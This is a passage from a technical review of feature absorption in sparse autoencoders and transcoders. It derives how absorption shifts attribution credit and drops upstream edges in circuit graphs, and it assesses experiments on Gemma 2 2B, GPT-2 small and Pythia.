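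When an SAE has more active latents, its letter latents fire on more of the right words but also on more wrong ones, so it is not simply better. No SAE's best letter latents classified as well as the linear probe.

Chanin and colleagues also tested how much the model's spelling depends on the main latents. They set the main latent for a word's true first letter to zero and raised the main latent for a random other letter to its usual level. With the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, this edit often changed the model's answer, but it worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. Absorption could explain the failures, since zeroing an inactive latent has no effect, but the model could also have kept another copy of the letter.

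### What the absorption rate misses

The metric only works up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. Around layer 18, attention heads copy the first letter from the word's token to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. In later layers, ablating a latent at the word's token has almost no effect, so step 5 fails even if the SAE still absorbs the letter.

The metric probably undercounts absorption in earlier layers. It requires that the main latents not fire at all, so it misses partial absorption. In the second row of the toy-model table, the child latent supplies about 78% of the parent feature, but the parent latent still fires weakly, so the metric would not count it. The metric also misses cases where two or more latents share the letter direction, because none of them exceeds the others by 1.0. Chanin and colleagues accepted this because they mainly wanted to show beyond doubt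 that absorption exists.

They also proposed a looser version that replaces ablation with projection. In the notation used earlier for SAEs, the share of the letter direction that latent $i$ supplies is

$$c_i = \frac{f_i(x)\,(v_i \cdot p)}{x \cdot p}$$

A word counts as absorbed if the main latents contribute less than one threshold amount and other latents together contribute more than a second. This version works at every layer without a spelling prompt and can detect both partial and shared absorption.

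Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) revised the metric along these lines in *SAEBench*, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, after manual inspection revealed cases the original had missed. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes another SAEBench score, the absorption fraction, which detects parent latents that fire more weakly than they should. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also measures absorption by projection and extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

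However, projection does not show whether the model uses what is measured. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, a "short" latent could supply the whole letter direction at the word's token and get a high absorption score, although the attention heads have already copied the letter elsewhere. Latents at that token would then have no causal effect on the spelling task. The stricter metric is therefore more informative about circuits where it works, even though it undercounts absorption.

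It is also unclear how much SAEBench absorption scores vary by chance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated six other SAEBench tests on the same SAE with different random seeds. The scores varied by about 0.2% on the steadiest test and by over 20% on the noisiest. Chanin left out the absorption test because it diagnoses one failure rather than measuring an SAE's overall quality.

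### Absorption in transcoders

Attribution graphs use transcoders, and the proof carries over to them with one change. Suppose an MLP layer responds to the parent feature $f_1$ by writing $g_1$, to the child feature $f_2$ by writing $g_2$, and to both by writing $g_1 + g_2$. Give the transcoder's latents the same encoders as before and the decoders $g_1$ and $g_2 + \delta g_1$. The prediction on "short" is then

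$$(1-\delta)\,g_1 + (g_2 + \delta g_1) = g_1 + g_2$$

It is correct for every $\delta$, and the sparsity penalty again falls as $\delta$ rises.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) uses SAEBench to compare absorption in SAEs and transcoders for the same MLP layers. It also tests skip transcoders, which add a linear path from the layer's input to its output. The table gives the paper's absorption scores, averaged over all the layers tested. A higher score means more absorption.

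| Model | Layers tested | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 30.0 | not tested | 31.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 6 | 32.0 | 48.8 | 40.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 45.1 | not tested | 46.1 |

The averages hide large differences between layers. At layer 0 of Llama 3.2 1B, the SAE scored 80.7 and the skip transcoder 4.7, but at layer 14 the SAE scored 0.1 and the skip transcoder 52.0. The margins of error are often around 20 points. Paulo and colleagues conclude that transcoders can show as much absorption as SAEs, but that the results are noisy. Based on the Pythia figures, plain transcoders may be worse, but those figures come from one small model. None of these results are for the cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues use for attribution graphs, so it is still unknown how often absorption occurs in them.

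### Another meaning of "absorption"

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use "absorption" to mean that several children collapse into a shared parent direction, for instance when an SAE represents apples, bananas and pears with a single "fruit" latent. The general latent replaces the specific ones, which is nearly the reverse of what happens to "short".

They derive when this collapse pays. Let $v$ be the parent direction and let each child have the direction $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$, where $r_i$ is specific to that child and $\alpha$ sets how much the children differ from one another. The directions $v$ and $r_i$ are orthogonal and have length 1. If $k$ children are present at once, the activation is

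$$x = k\,v + \alpha\sum_i r_i$$

and the SAE pays a cost $\lambda$ for each active latent. With one latent per child, reconstruction is perfect and the cost is $\lambda k$. With only a parent latent, the SAE loses the children's specific parts, and the cost is $\alpha^2 k + \lambda$. The parent latent alone is at least as cheap when

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.50 for two children and 0.31 for five. Collapse becomes easier when more children are present at once or when they are more similar.

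For a single child, the parent latent never gives the lower loss, because its loss is $\alpha^2 + \lambda$ and the child latent's is $\lambda$. Spelling is such a case, since a token is only one word. The child latent writes $v + \alpha r_i$, the parent's direction together with its own, and no separate parent latent fires. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, but in the HiPACE comparison it is the alternative to absorption. Zhang and colleagues state that their theorem does not predict absorption in the earlier sense.

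The evidence for the theorem in real SAEs is mixed. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a test on 50 word families in Pythia-160M. They predicted that families with a lower threshold would more often have a single latent that was the strongest for most of their words, with a correlation of $-0.6$ or below. The correlation was $+0.41$, which they attribute mainly to differences in family size.

They then developed another measure, which compares how well the SAE's decoder directions match a family's parent direction with how well they match its children. On families not used to develop it, the measure correlated with the threshold in the predicted direction, at $-0.61$ in layer 6 and $-0.91$ in layer 11. This suggests that the SAE's decoder directions reflect word families, but the evidence comes from only one small model.

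Their intervention also shows that a parent can be hard to separate from its children. Adding either the parent direction or a child direction to the model's activations raised the logit for the parent category by the same median amount, 0.0523, relative to alternatives. If an SAE did merge children into their parent, the bias in a circuit would instead favor the general latent, which would get credit for the effects of specific features.

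## How absorption moves credit from the parent to the child

When a child latent absorbs the parent feature's direction, the credit for that direction's effects also moves to the child. The size of the shift can be derived from the definitions of absorption and ablation. This derivation is not a published finding, and it shows what must happen if certain assumptions hold, but not how often they hold in real models.

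### The shift on a single prompt

In the set-up of Chanin and colleagues' proof, $f_1$ is the direction for "starts with S", $f_2$ is the direction for "short", and the activation on the word "short" is $x = f_1 + f_2$. Suppose the output depends linearly on the two features, with weight $a$ on the parent and $b$ on the child:

$$m(x) = a\,(f_1\cdot x) + b\,(f_2\cdot x)$$

On "short", the output is $a+b$. Erasing $f_1$ from the activation lowers the output by $a$, and erasing $f_2$ lowers it by $b$, so these are their true credits.

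A circuit built from latents divides the same activation differently. If $\delta$ is the degree of absorption, the parent latent has activation $1-\delta$ and writes $f_1$, while the child latent has activation 1 and writes $f_2 + \delta f_1$. To ablate a latent exactly, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* sets its activation to zero and leaves the SAE's error term unchanged. The activation then loses exactly what the latent wrote, and the output falls by

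$$\text{parent latent: } (1-\delta)\,a \qquad\qquad \text{child latent: } b + \delta a$$

Absorption has moved $\delta a$ of credit from the parent to the child. The total is still $a+b$, so checking that the scores add up to the output would not reveal the shift.

The table uses $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$. The two middle rows match the partial absorption in Chanin and colleagues' toy SAEs, which was 0.33 when the child feature sometimes occurred without its parent and 0.78 when the parent feature varied in strength.

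| $\delta$ | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (true credits) | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.20 |

The child latent overtakes the parent latent once $\delta$ exceeds $\tfrac12(1 - b/a)$, which is 0.4 here.

If $b = 0$, the model doesn't use the word's identity for this task. The child latent still gets a credit of $\delta a$ and enters the circuit, while at full absorption the parent latent is left out. The "short" latent in Gemma 2 2B may be close to this case, since ablating it had no significant effect after Chanin and colleagues removed the letter direction from its decoder.

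Absorption can hide more when $b$ is negative. With $b = -0.4$, the child feature works against the correct answer, but at full absorption its latent gets $+0.6$ credit and appears to support it. With $b = -1$, the two effects cancel and neither latent gets any credit, even though erasing either feature would change the output by 1.

### Why a better gradient does not help

The output is a linear function of the latents' activations, so gradient estimates match exact ablation here. Both methods assign the parent's credit to the child latent.

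The choice of corrupted prompt can change the scores. The next table shows how patching one feature or one latent changes the output on "short" at full absorption, again with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$. It excludes any features specific to the replacement word.

| Replacement word | Parent feature | Child feature | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
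| "snake" | 0 | −0.2 | +1.0 | −1.2 |

With "dog", the parent latent again gets no score, because it is silent on both prompts.

"Short" and "snake" both start with S, so the parent feature should get no credit. But the parent latent is silent on "short" and active on "snake", so patching its "snake" activation into the "short" run adds a second copy of the letter direction. The output rises by 1, which usually indicates that a component works against the correct answer. Patching both latents together gives the true change of −0.2. Large opposite scores for a parent and child latent on a same-letter pair are therefore a possible sign of absorption, but either score alone would be misleading.

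### Where the upstream edge goes

A circuit describes both how much each latent contributes to the output and what causes each latent to fire. Full absorption distorts the second part more than the first.

Suppose two earlier components contribute to the activation on "short". Component $L$ detects the first letter and writes $f_1$, and component $W$ detects the word and writes $f_2$. The table shows what happens at $\delta = 1$ when a researcher removes one component and reruns the SAE.

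| | Both present | Without $L$ | Without $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | $f_1 + f_2$ | $f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Parent latent | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Child latent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reconstruction | $f_1 + f_2$ | $f_1 + f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Error | 0 | $-f_1$ | 0 |
| Output | $a + b$ | $b$ | $a$ |

Removing $L$ changes neither latent. The child latent's encoder direction is $f_2$, which is orthogonal to what $L$ writes, so the latent still fires and adds the letter direction to the reconstruction. The real activation no longer contains that direction, so the error changes from zero to $-f_1$. The error node therefore carries the whole effect of $L$ on the output.

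In an attribution graph for this prompt, the edge from $L$ to the child latent has weight $f_1\cdot f_2 = 0$, and the edge from $W$ has weight 1. Error nodes have no incoming edges in Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, so $L$ has no path to the output through this layer. The graph credits $W$ with $a+b$, although its true effect is $b$. If $b=0$, $W$ gets all the credit despite having no effect, and $L$, which is responsible for the effect, gets none. The graph still looks complete because the edge from $W$ fully accounts for the child latent's activation.

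Marks and colleagues' circuits allow edges into error nodes, and their edge formula would recover the right totals. $L$ has an edge worth $a$ to the error node. $W$ has an edge worth $a+b$ to the child latent and one worth $-a$ to the error node, for a total of $b$. However, their method discards nodes with small effects before it computes any edges. If the SAE reconstructs both prompts perfectly, the error is zero on both, so the error node's score is zero and the method drops it.

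Real SAEs always leave some error, so the node may survive for other reasons. The reader would then see the letter detector feeding into something unlabelled. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the related criticism that the interpretable part of these circuits depends on an uninterpreted remainder.

### When the parent latent comes back

The last column of the table shows a second problem. Without $W$, the child latent switches off and the parent latent switches on in its place. The output loses $a+b$ from the first change and regains $a$ from the second, so it falls by only $b$. A standard graph keeps the set of active latents fixed, so it leaves out the parent latent's contribution and predicts a fall of $a+b$.

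Li's margin graph, which reselects the active latents after an intervention, would correct this. In Li's experiments, newly active latents accounted for 33–39% of the squared change in activations on the public TopK pairs, although Li did not check whether any of them were absorbed parents. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a similar search for inactive latents that are "one ablation away" from firing, and the parent latent here is an example.

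Selecting again wouldn't help with $L$, though. Removing $L$ leaves the same latents active with the same values, so an accurate prediction of the latents would show no change. The entire effect is in the error, which these graphs hold constant.

### The same problem in a transcoder

If an MLP layer writes $g_1$ in response to $f_1$ and $g_2$ in response to $f_2$, its Jacobian is

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = g_1 f_1^\top + g_2 f_2^\top$$

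A transcoder with full absorption has only the child latent active on "short", which gives

$$J_{\text{transcoder}} = (g_1 + g_2)\, f_2^\top$$

The two produce the same output on this prompt, but the transcoder's output doesn't respond to the letter at all and responds too strongly to the word. The graph is missing only $L$'s effect through this MLP layer. $L$ may still have edges in the graph, because its output also continues along the residual stream to later layers.

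The closest published result is a small experiment in Olah's *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025). The layer computes the absolute value of each input separately, and a transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly this. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of a single point, with the first three inputs equal to 1 and the rest 0. The transcoder learned a latent for that point, and the latents for the first three inputs no longer fired on it.

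The transcoder's Jacobian was also wrong on the repeated point. Each of the three outputs seemed to depend on all three inputs, when in the real layer each depends on only one. The amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty determined how strong the false dependence was.

In the experiment, a specific latent displaces general ones, which gives the wrong causes for an output. This isn't quite absorption, because Olah's layer has no feature for the repeated point, whereas "short" is a real feature of the activation in the derivation. Olah also describes the note as very preliminary.

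For larger models, Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of interventions in the local replacement model with their effects in the real model. One layer after the intervention, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew in later layers. Missing edges of this kind could contribute to these discrepancies, but so could many other approximations.

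### Partial absorption keeps the edge but weakens it

When $\delta$ is below 1, the parent latent still fires and stays in the graph. Its input of $1-\delta$ is the sum of an edge of $+1$ from $L$ and an edge of $-\delta$ from $W$. Multiplying along the paths and keeping the signs gives $a$ for $L$ and

$$-\delta a + (b + \delta a) = b$$

for $W$. Both are correct for any partial absorption, so a method that sums signed effects can trace the letter back to its source even though it gives the two latents the wrong credit.

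Ameisen and colleagues' pruning score does not preserve this result, because it uses each input's share of the absolute total. At $\delta = 0.78$, the parent latent supplies 0.22 of an output of 1.2, or 18%. $L$ supplies $1/1.78$ of the parent latent's input, or 56%, so $L$'s influence on the output is 10%. The table gives the same calculation for other values of $\delta$, assuming $L$ and $W$ are the only inputs.

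| $\delta$ | Influence of $L$ | Influence of $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 17% |
| 0.33 | 42% | 58% |
| 0.78 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

On a real prompt with hundreds of nodes, pruning could remove a letter detector with a reduced score well before absorption is complete.

### Averaging over many prompts

A graph for one prompt gives the child latent too much credit, but averaging over a dataset can drop that latent, as the earlier example with 25 words showed. This problem is clearer when absorption is common. Suppose every word in the dataset starts with S. Twenty of the words have latents that fully absorb the letter, and each of these words appears in 2% of the prompts. The parent latent fires on the remaining 60%. Again let $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, with the same $b$ for each of the 20 words, and let ablation set latents to zero.

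| | True features | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Average credit of the parent | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Average credit of each child | 0.004 | 0.024 |
| All 20 children together | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Nodes above a threshold of 0.1 | parent only | parent only |
| Faithfulness of the resulting circuit | 0.93 | 0.56 |

Each child latent gets six times as much credit as its feature should, but still falls far below the threshold. The circuit therefore contains only the parent latent, so it produces nothing on the 40% of prompts where that latent is inactive. A circuit with only the true parent feature would produce 1.0 of the full 1.2 on those prompts.

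The faithfulness score of 0.56 obscures this pattern because it averages a perfect result on 60% of prompts with a complete failure on the rest. Someone who saw only the average might think the circuit was missing some general component. Scores for individual prompts would show the split.

A lower threshold of 0.02 admits all 20 child latents. The circuit then has 21 latents and is perfectly faithful, but it attributes 44% of the behaviour to word-specific latents, although the word-specific features account for 7%. Chanin and colleagues warned that absorption could greatly increase the number of latents needed to describe a behaviour.

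Whether a child latent passes the threshold depends mostly on how often its word occurs. With a threshold of 0.1, the word would have to appear in more than 8.3% of the prompts. The word's position can matter too. When prompts follow a template, Marks and colleagues treat the same latent at two positions as two nodes, so a latent whose word appears equally often at either position gets two scores of 0.012. On free text, they sum a latent's effects over all positions before averaging.

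### Is it only a misleading label?

One objection is that the attribution is correct and only the label "short" is misleading, in which case a better label would fix the problem.

This is right for the effects of individual nodes. If the latent is labeled "the word 'short', including its first letter", then $b + \delta a$ is exactly the credit it should have, and that value is enough to predict the result of deleting the latent.

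Getting such a label takes care, however. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats the encoder and decoder as separate operations that may each have their own interpretation, and notes that earlier work usually identified a latent by its decoder alone. But the text that activates a latent mainly shows what its encoder detects. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that latents with clear descriptions based on such text can have weak or unexpected effects.

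Marks and colleagues judged the latents in their biography classifier by looking at the text that activated each latent and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. Even with both, they could miss that a latent had absorbed a letter feature. In ordinary text, ablating the "short" latent would probably change predictions about what comes after the word, and the letter S would matter only when the next token depends on spelling.

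Labels can also be wrong in the other direction, when researchers give a specific latent the label of a more general one. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first labeled a latent as representing sums that end in 5, but it represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9.

The score is the sum $b + \delta a$, so a better label also doesn't show how much of the credit comes from each feature. Separating the two parts requires another experiment, such as removing the letter direction from the latent's decoder before ablating it.

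The objection fails for upstream edges because renaming the latent doesn't create an edge from $L$, and the only input in the graph is still the word's identity. The better label could even make the graph more misleading, because a latent for "'short', including its first letter" with only word inputs looks exactly like a stored spelling. Olah similarly distinguishes using latents to describe what an activation contains, where any understandable set of directions is legitimate, from using them to describe how a model computes something, where the description can be false.

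It also fails for claims about other inputs or interventions. With $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, the graph for "short" predicts that disabling the letter detector leaves the output at 1.2, but the output would fall to 0.2. The graph also suggests that the model would need a stored spelling for each new word, but the general feature would handle any word that starts with S.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in a toy model that computes Boolean functions with a known circuit. The transcoders could match the model's behaviour while replacing a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. Labelling each latent more accurately would not restore the missing steps.

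### What the derivation assumes

The formulas assume a linear readout, orthogonal features and, for the missing edge, full absorption.

Without a linear readout, gradient estimates can differ from exact ablation, and the credit no longer splits neatly into $a$ and $b$. But with any readout, ablating the child latent at full absorption removes both features at once, so the child latent gets credit for their joint effect and the parent latent gets none.

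This can be an advantage when either the letter feature or a stored spelling is enough on its own to produce the S. Testing one feature at a time would give both zero credit, but the child latent contains both, so it gets full credit. A node that matters is then included, although we can't tell from the circuit that there are two mechanisms.

Orthogonality matters less for the latents' credits than for their inputs. If the features overlap but the latents still have the activations given above, the credits follow the same formulas, where $a$ and $b$ are now the effects of erasing each feature's contribution. The edge is missing, however, because the child latent's encoder direction is orthogonal to $f_1$. If the two instead had a cosine similarity of 0.1, $L$ would have an edge about a tenth as strong as $W$'s.

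A trained encoder could also learn to respond to the letter, because the letter is always present when the word is. For example, an encoder direction of $f_2 + 0.5 f_1$ gives a score of 1.5 on "short" and 0.5 on "snake", so a threshold of 1 separates them. $L$ would then have an edge half as strong as $W$'s. In Chanin and colleagues' basic toy model, the child latent's encoder responded only to the child feature. The upstream result applies to real graphs only to the extent that this is also true of absorbing latents in language models.

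The derivation also assumes that the model uses the same letter feature for every S word. If the model instead uses a stored spelling for "short", the true $a$ on this prompt is zero and the credit assigned to the child latent is correct.

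## What existing experiments show about the bias

No published experiment appears to have measured this bias on a circuit whose true structure is known. Chanin and colleagues warn about circuits of latents, but nobody seems to have quantified the effect they warn about.

Measuring the bias would require knowing, for the same prompts, how much credit the parent feature deserves and how much credit a method gives to the latents. The ablation of the "short" latent in Gemma 2 2B comes closest, but it supplies only the second quantity, because the model may have looked up the letter S from the word in its first layers.

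The first quantity is hard to obtain in a real model. Zhang and colleagues added word-family directions to Pythia-160M's activations and this affected its output, but parent and child directions worked equally well, so the experiment could not separate the parent's credit from the child's. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from experiments designed to answer other questions.

### When another latent outranks the letter latents

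In one small experiment on the spelling task, researchers tested Gemma 2 2B on 5,000 prompts. Each prompt gave the first letters of a few example words, then asked for the first letter of another word, which always began with E. The researchers scored each latent in a layer-5 SAE by multiplying its activation by its gradient. Averaged over the prompts, two latents scored about ten times as high as any other. A sparse circuit for this task would presumably keep those two and ablate the rest.

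On about 20% of the prompts, however, some other latent ranked first, as happened with the token "Env". Absorption would produce roughly this pattern, with general letter latents covering most words and other latents replacing them on the rest.

If the latents that took over had absorbed the letter direction, their decoder directions should partly align with those of the two main latents. But their cosine similarity with the closer main latent exceeded 0.025 in only 6% of these cases, whereas nearly a quarter of all latents in the SAE exceeded that threshold.

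Chance would give about the same baseline. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions is typically around $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.021$. A random direction has about a 22% chance of having a cosine above 0.025 with at least one of two others. The latents that took over were therefore less similar to the main latents than random directions would be. An absorbing latent should have a cosine well above chance. For example, the "short" latent and the main S latent would have a cosine of about 0.07 ($0.12 \times 0.6$) if they shared only the probe's S direction.

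So the experiment is evidence against absorption being the usual reason the top latent changes. It doesn't rule absorption out, partly because the researchers compared latents with a main latent, which is a poorer reference than a linear probe for the letter. SAEBench's absorption test, as *AbsTopK* (2025) describes it, applies the same threshold of 0.025 but compares each latent with the probe. An absorbing latent might have a cosine of 0.05 with the probe, at the low end of what Chanin and colleagues found. If the main latent's own cosine with the probe were 0.4, the cosine between the two latents would be only 0.02, which is below the threshold.

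The percentages are also hard to interpret. A different latent can rank first while the main latents are still firing, so 20% is not an absorption rate. The 6% counts prompts, of which roughly 1,000 had a different top latent. If a few latents recurred in those prompts, the figure describes those few. The researchers also inferred the two-latent circuit from the averages instead of running a circuit search, which might have kept some of the other latents.

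The researchers themselves suggest that the SAE has backup latents, which promote E on exactly those words where the main two do not. Unlike the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over after an ablation, these latents would act without one. Encoder directions could help distinguish backup latents from absorption. The researchers expect a backup latent's encoder to be nearly orthogonal to those of the main latents. In Chanin and colleagues' proof, complete absorption gives the parent latent the encoder $f_1 - f_2$ and the child latent the encoder $f_2$, so their cosine is $-0.71$. Real SAEs would show a weaker negative cosine, if any.

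They also considered whether one latent could take over another's effect on the output without any absorption in the activations. They saw no reason training would produce this, because the sparsity penalty depends on activations, not on effects on the output.

A simpler possible explanation is that the model can produce an E in several ways and, for "Env", relies on information about that specific token. The attribution would then be correct. Removing the letter direction from the top latent's decoder, as Chanin and colleagues did for "short", would help decide between these explanations.

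### A latent for one year

Researchers already had a neuron-level account of how GPT-2 small predicts a year later than a given start year. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien found MLP neurons that together raise the logits of years after the start year and lower those of years before it. They drew a heatmap for each neuron, with start years on one axis and predicted years on the other, and the neurons showed this pattern over a wide range of start years.

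Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* repeats the analysis with latents. The researchers, from an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 latents on GPT-2 small and built an attribution graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten likeliest answers, they took the 16 latents with the strongest edges to it. They then ran the prompt with every possible start year and measured which years each latent promoted. Some of the latents they describe are much narrower than the neurons:

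| Latent | Start years on which it has an effect | Years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | all, with little variation | above 12, mainly above 60 |
| 407684 | all, with little variation | above about 15 |
| 451291 | many, with gaps | mainly above 39 |
| 402486 | below 27 | low years, against the task |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | 10 to about 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | around 11 |

Goodfire says that latents like 349410 look more like special-case lookups than the neurons do. If the neuron account is right, a reader of this graph could mistake part of a general comparison for a stored fact about the year 11. Absorption would cause this kind of mistake, although Goodfire does not mention absorption.

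The details do not fit absorption well, however. If latent 349410 had absorbed a general "later than the start year" feature, the general latents should be inactive when the start year is 11. But every latent in the table comes from the graph for 1711, so the broad latents 425104 and 407684 were both active on that prompt, and 425104 had the strongest edge to the answer 18. Latent 349410 also promotes numbers around 11 rather than all later numbers. In ordinary text it isn't specific to the year 11, since it fires before numbers under 30 in timestamps, dates and forum posts.

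Latent 461858 comes closer to computing a real comparison, though only over a narrow range, and Goodfire suspects that similar latents handle other start years. This would be feature splitting, which divides attribution among several latents without any general latent failing to activate.

Latent 451291 is the better candidate for absorption. It promotes later years on many prompts but has no effect for certain start years, and absorption leaves such gaps in a parent latent. Goodfire suggests the pattern may reflect more complicated logic. Showing that it is absorption would require finding another latent that produces the same effect for those start years. That latent might well be missing from the table, because the researchers chose their latents from a prompt on which 451291 was active.

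Selecting latents from a single prompt could also explain why they are narrow. A graph for 1711 can include a latent that acts only on the start year 11, but not one that acts only on 52. The neuron study combined scores from many prompts, and averaging over 100 start years would divide the score of a single-year latent by 100. Goodfire acknowledges that combining prompts might remove some distracting latents and leave a circuit more like the original. The two studies differ in both their units and how they selected them, and it is unclear which difference matters more.

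### Cross-layer transcoders that skip a step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* has the clearest evidence that sparsity can distort a circuit, because the researchers built the model themselves and knew the answer. Their toy model has four inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is. The first MLP layer has four neurons, which handle the two XORs:

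$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. If $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, then $e = 1$ and $f = 0$. The second layer has one neuron, $i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 only if both XORs are true. If someone ablates that neuron, no other part of the network can produce the answer.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced both layers perfectly using only eight first-layer latents and no second-layer latents. Four of the eight each activated on one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false. A graph built from this transcoder would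 contain a lookup table and no AND step. Transcoders trained separately for each layer did have the AND step, with second-layer latents that responded only to the XOR results.

Here the latent for a specific combination gets the credit for the general feature, as a child latent would under absorption. The combination "$a$ and $c$ positive, $b$ and $d$ negative" implies "both XORs are true", just as "short" implies "starts with S". But an absorbed parent latent still fires on most of its inputs, while the AND feature has no active latent on any input, and its credit goes to latents in an earlier layer.

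The incentive is also much like the one behind absorption. A latent that is already active can write to another layer with little added penalty. Some training penalties multiply a latent's activation by the length of its whole decoder, taken over all the layers it writes to. Writing a vector of length 1 to each of two layers then adds a penalty of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ with one latent, compared with 2 for two separate latents. Complete absorption of a parent by a child latent with a decoder of fixed length reduces the penalty by exactly the same amount. The toy result therefore makes it more believable that sparsity leads to misassigned credit, but it does not measure absorption. The toy setup also had only 16 inputs and 32 latents per layer, which made a lookup table unusually easy to fit.

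*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* adds preliminary evidence from language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder had over three times as many active latents in its first layer as in later layers, while single-layer transcoders with matched training had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the top answer came from the first two layers of a cross-layer transcoder, whereas the contributions from single-layer transcoders built up steadily with depth.

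The researchers then compared graphs for one memorised text, the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The single-layer graph had one group of latents for forms of the word "sell" and another for present-tense verbs in general. The verb latents fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of such verbs, and on none of 20 controls. When the researchers reversed the verb latents at modest strength, the model predicted "selling" instead, and its prediction shifted similarly on a licence they had invented. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the verb latents. Its "sell" latents drew mostly on early latents that identify individual tokens, as if the model had simply memorised the sentence.

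This is probably the closest thing to the bias in a real language model, since a general feature disappears from the graph and the attribution goes to latents tied to particular tokens. But nobody knows the true circuit for this prompt, and the model may have memorised the sentence, in which case the cross-layer graph is the accurate one. The steering experiment shows that the verb direction can change the answer, but not that the model needed it to produce "sell".

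### Circuits that change from one example to the next

If absorption often replaces general latents with specific ones, the circuits for different examples of a task should have few latents in common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures this overlap on six tasks, including two-digit addition, the task with two names and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers kept the top 10% of units by attribution score as that example's circuit. The task circuit contains the units found in at least half of the example circuits. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit.

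Most of the study concerns attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons in five models, but the researchers repeated it with SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B. In that model, reuse was 91–100% for heads and blocks on every task, but averaged 17.3% for latents and 9.4% for neurons.

Widespread absorption would explain the low reuse, and the paper lists absorption among the problems that might confound results from circuits of latents. But neurons were reused even less, and absorption in an SAE can't explain that. For addition, reuse was 41% for latents and 4% for neurons. This also counts against a simple absorption explanation, because it shows that an SAE can provide units that recur across many different sums.

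A comparison of SAE sizes also gives little support to the idea that absorption is the main cause. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs, so if absorption is the main cause, reuse should fall as SAEs get wider. When the researchers retested three tasks with SAEs about four times as wide, reuse fell slightly for addition and stayed the same for the other two. They did not measure absorption in either set of SAEs, so this is only a rough check.

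The task with two names produced the most suggestive result. Setting all 256 latents in its task circuit to zero left the model's accuracy at 100%, but zeroing each example's own top 10% of latents lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20. A drop of 12 makes the name about 160,000 times less likely. The researchers conclude that the latents in the task circuit represent the sentence template, while the ones that select the name differ from example to example.

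A general "copy the name that occurs once" feature that was absorbed into latents for individual names would produce this pattern. But a model without any absorption would produce it too, because the answer is a different name each time and a latent for "Mary" should matter only when Mary is involved. The comparison is also uneven, because the top 10% for one example is at least 1,000 latents, about four times as many as the task circuit contains.

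The unchanged accuracy is itself weak evidence. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which tests SHAP, a standard method for dividing credit among inputs, on SAE latents, warns against concluding that no latent carries an effect because an ablation changed nothing. A deletion may shift many latents by amounts too small to detect. In that study, most of the associations between attribution scores and measured causal effects did not survive correction for multiple comparisons, so the scores can also be wrong. That seems less likely for the reuse results, since gradient scores and relevance patching largely agreed on which circuits of latents had high reuse ($r = 0.92$).

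The researchers also tested whether a circuit matters more to its own task than to others. On average, a task lost 28.3% more of its baseline accuracy when they removed its own latents than when they removed another task's. The gap was almost the same for neurons (29.7%), but there was none for heads or blocks. Circuits of latents can therefore capture what is particular to a task, but this does not show whether they describe it at the right level of generality. Twenty word-specific latents that had each absorbed a letter could be just as specific to spelling as one general latent.

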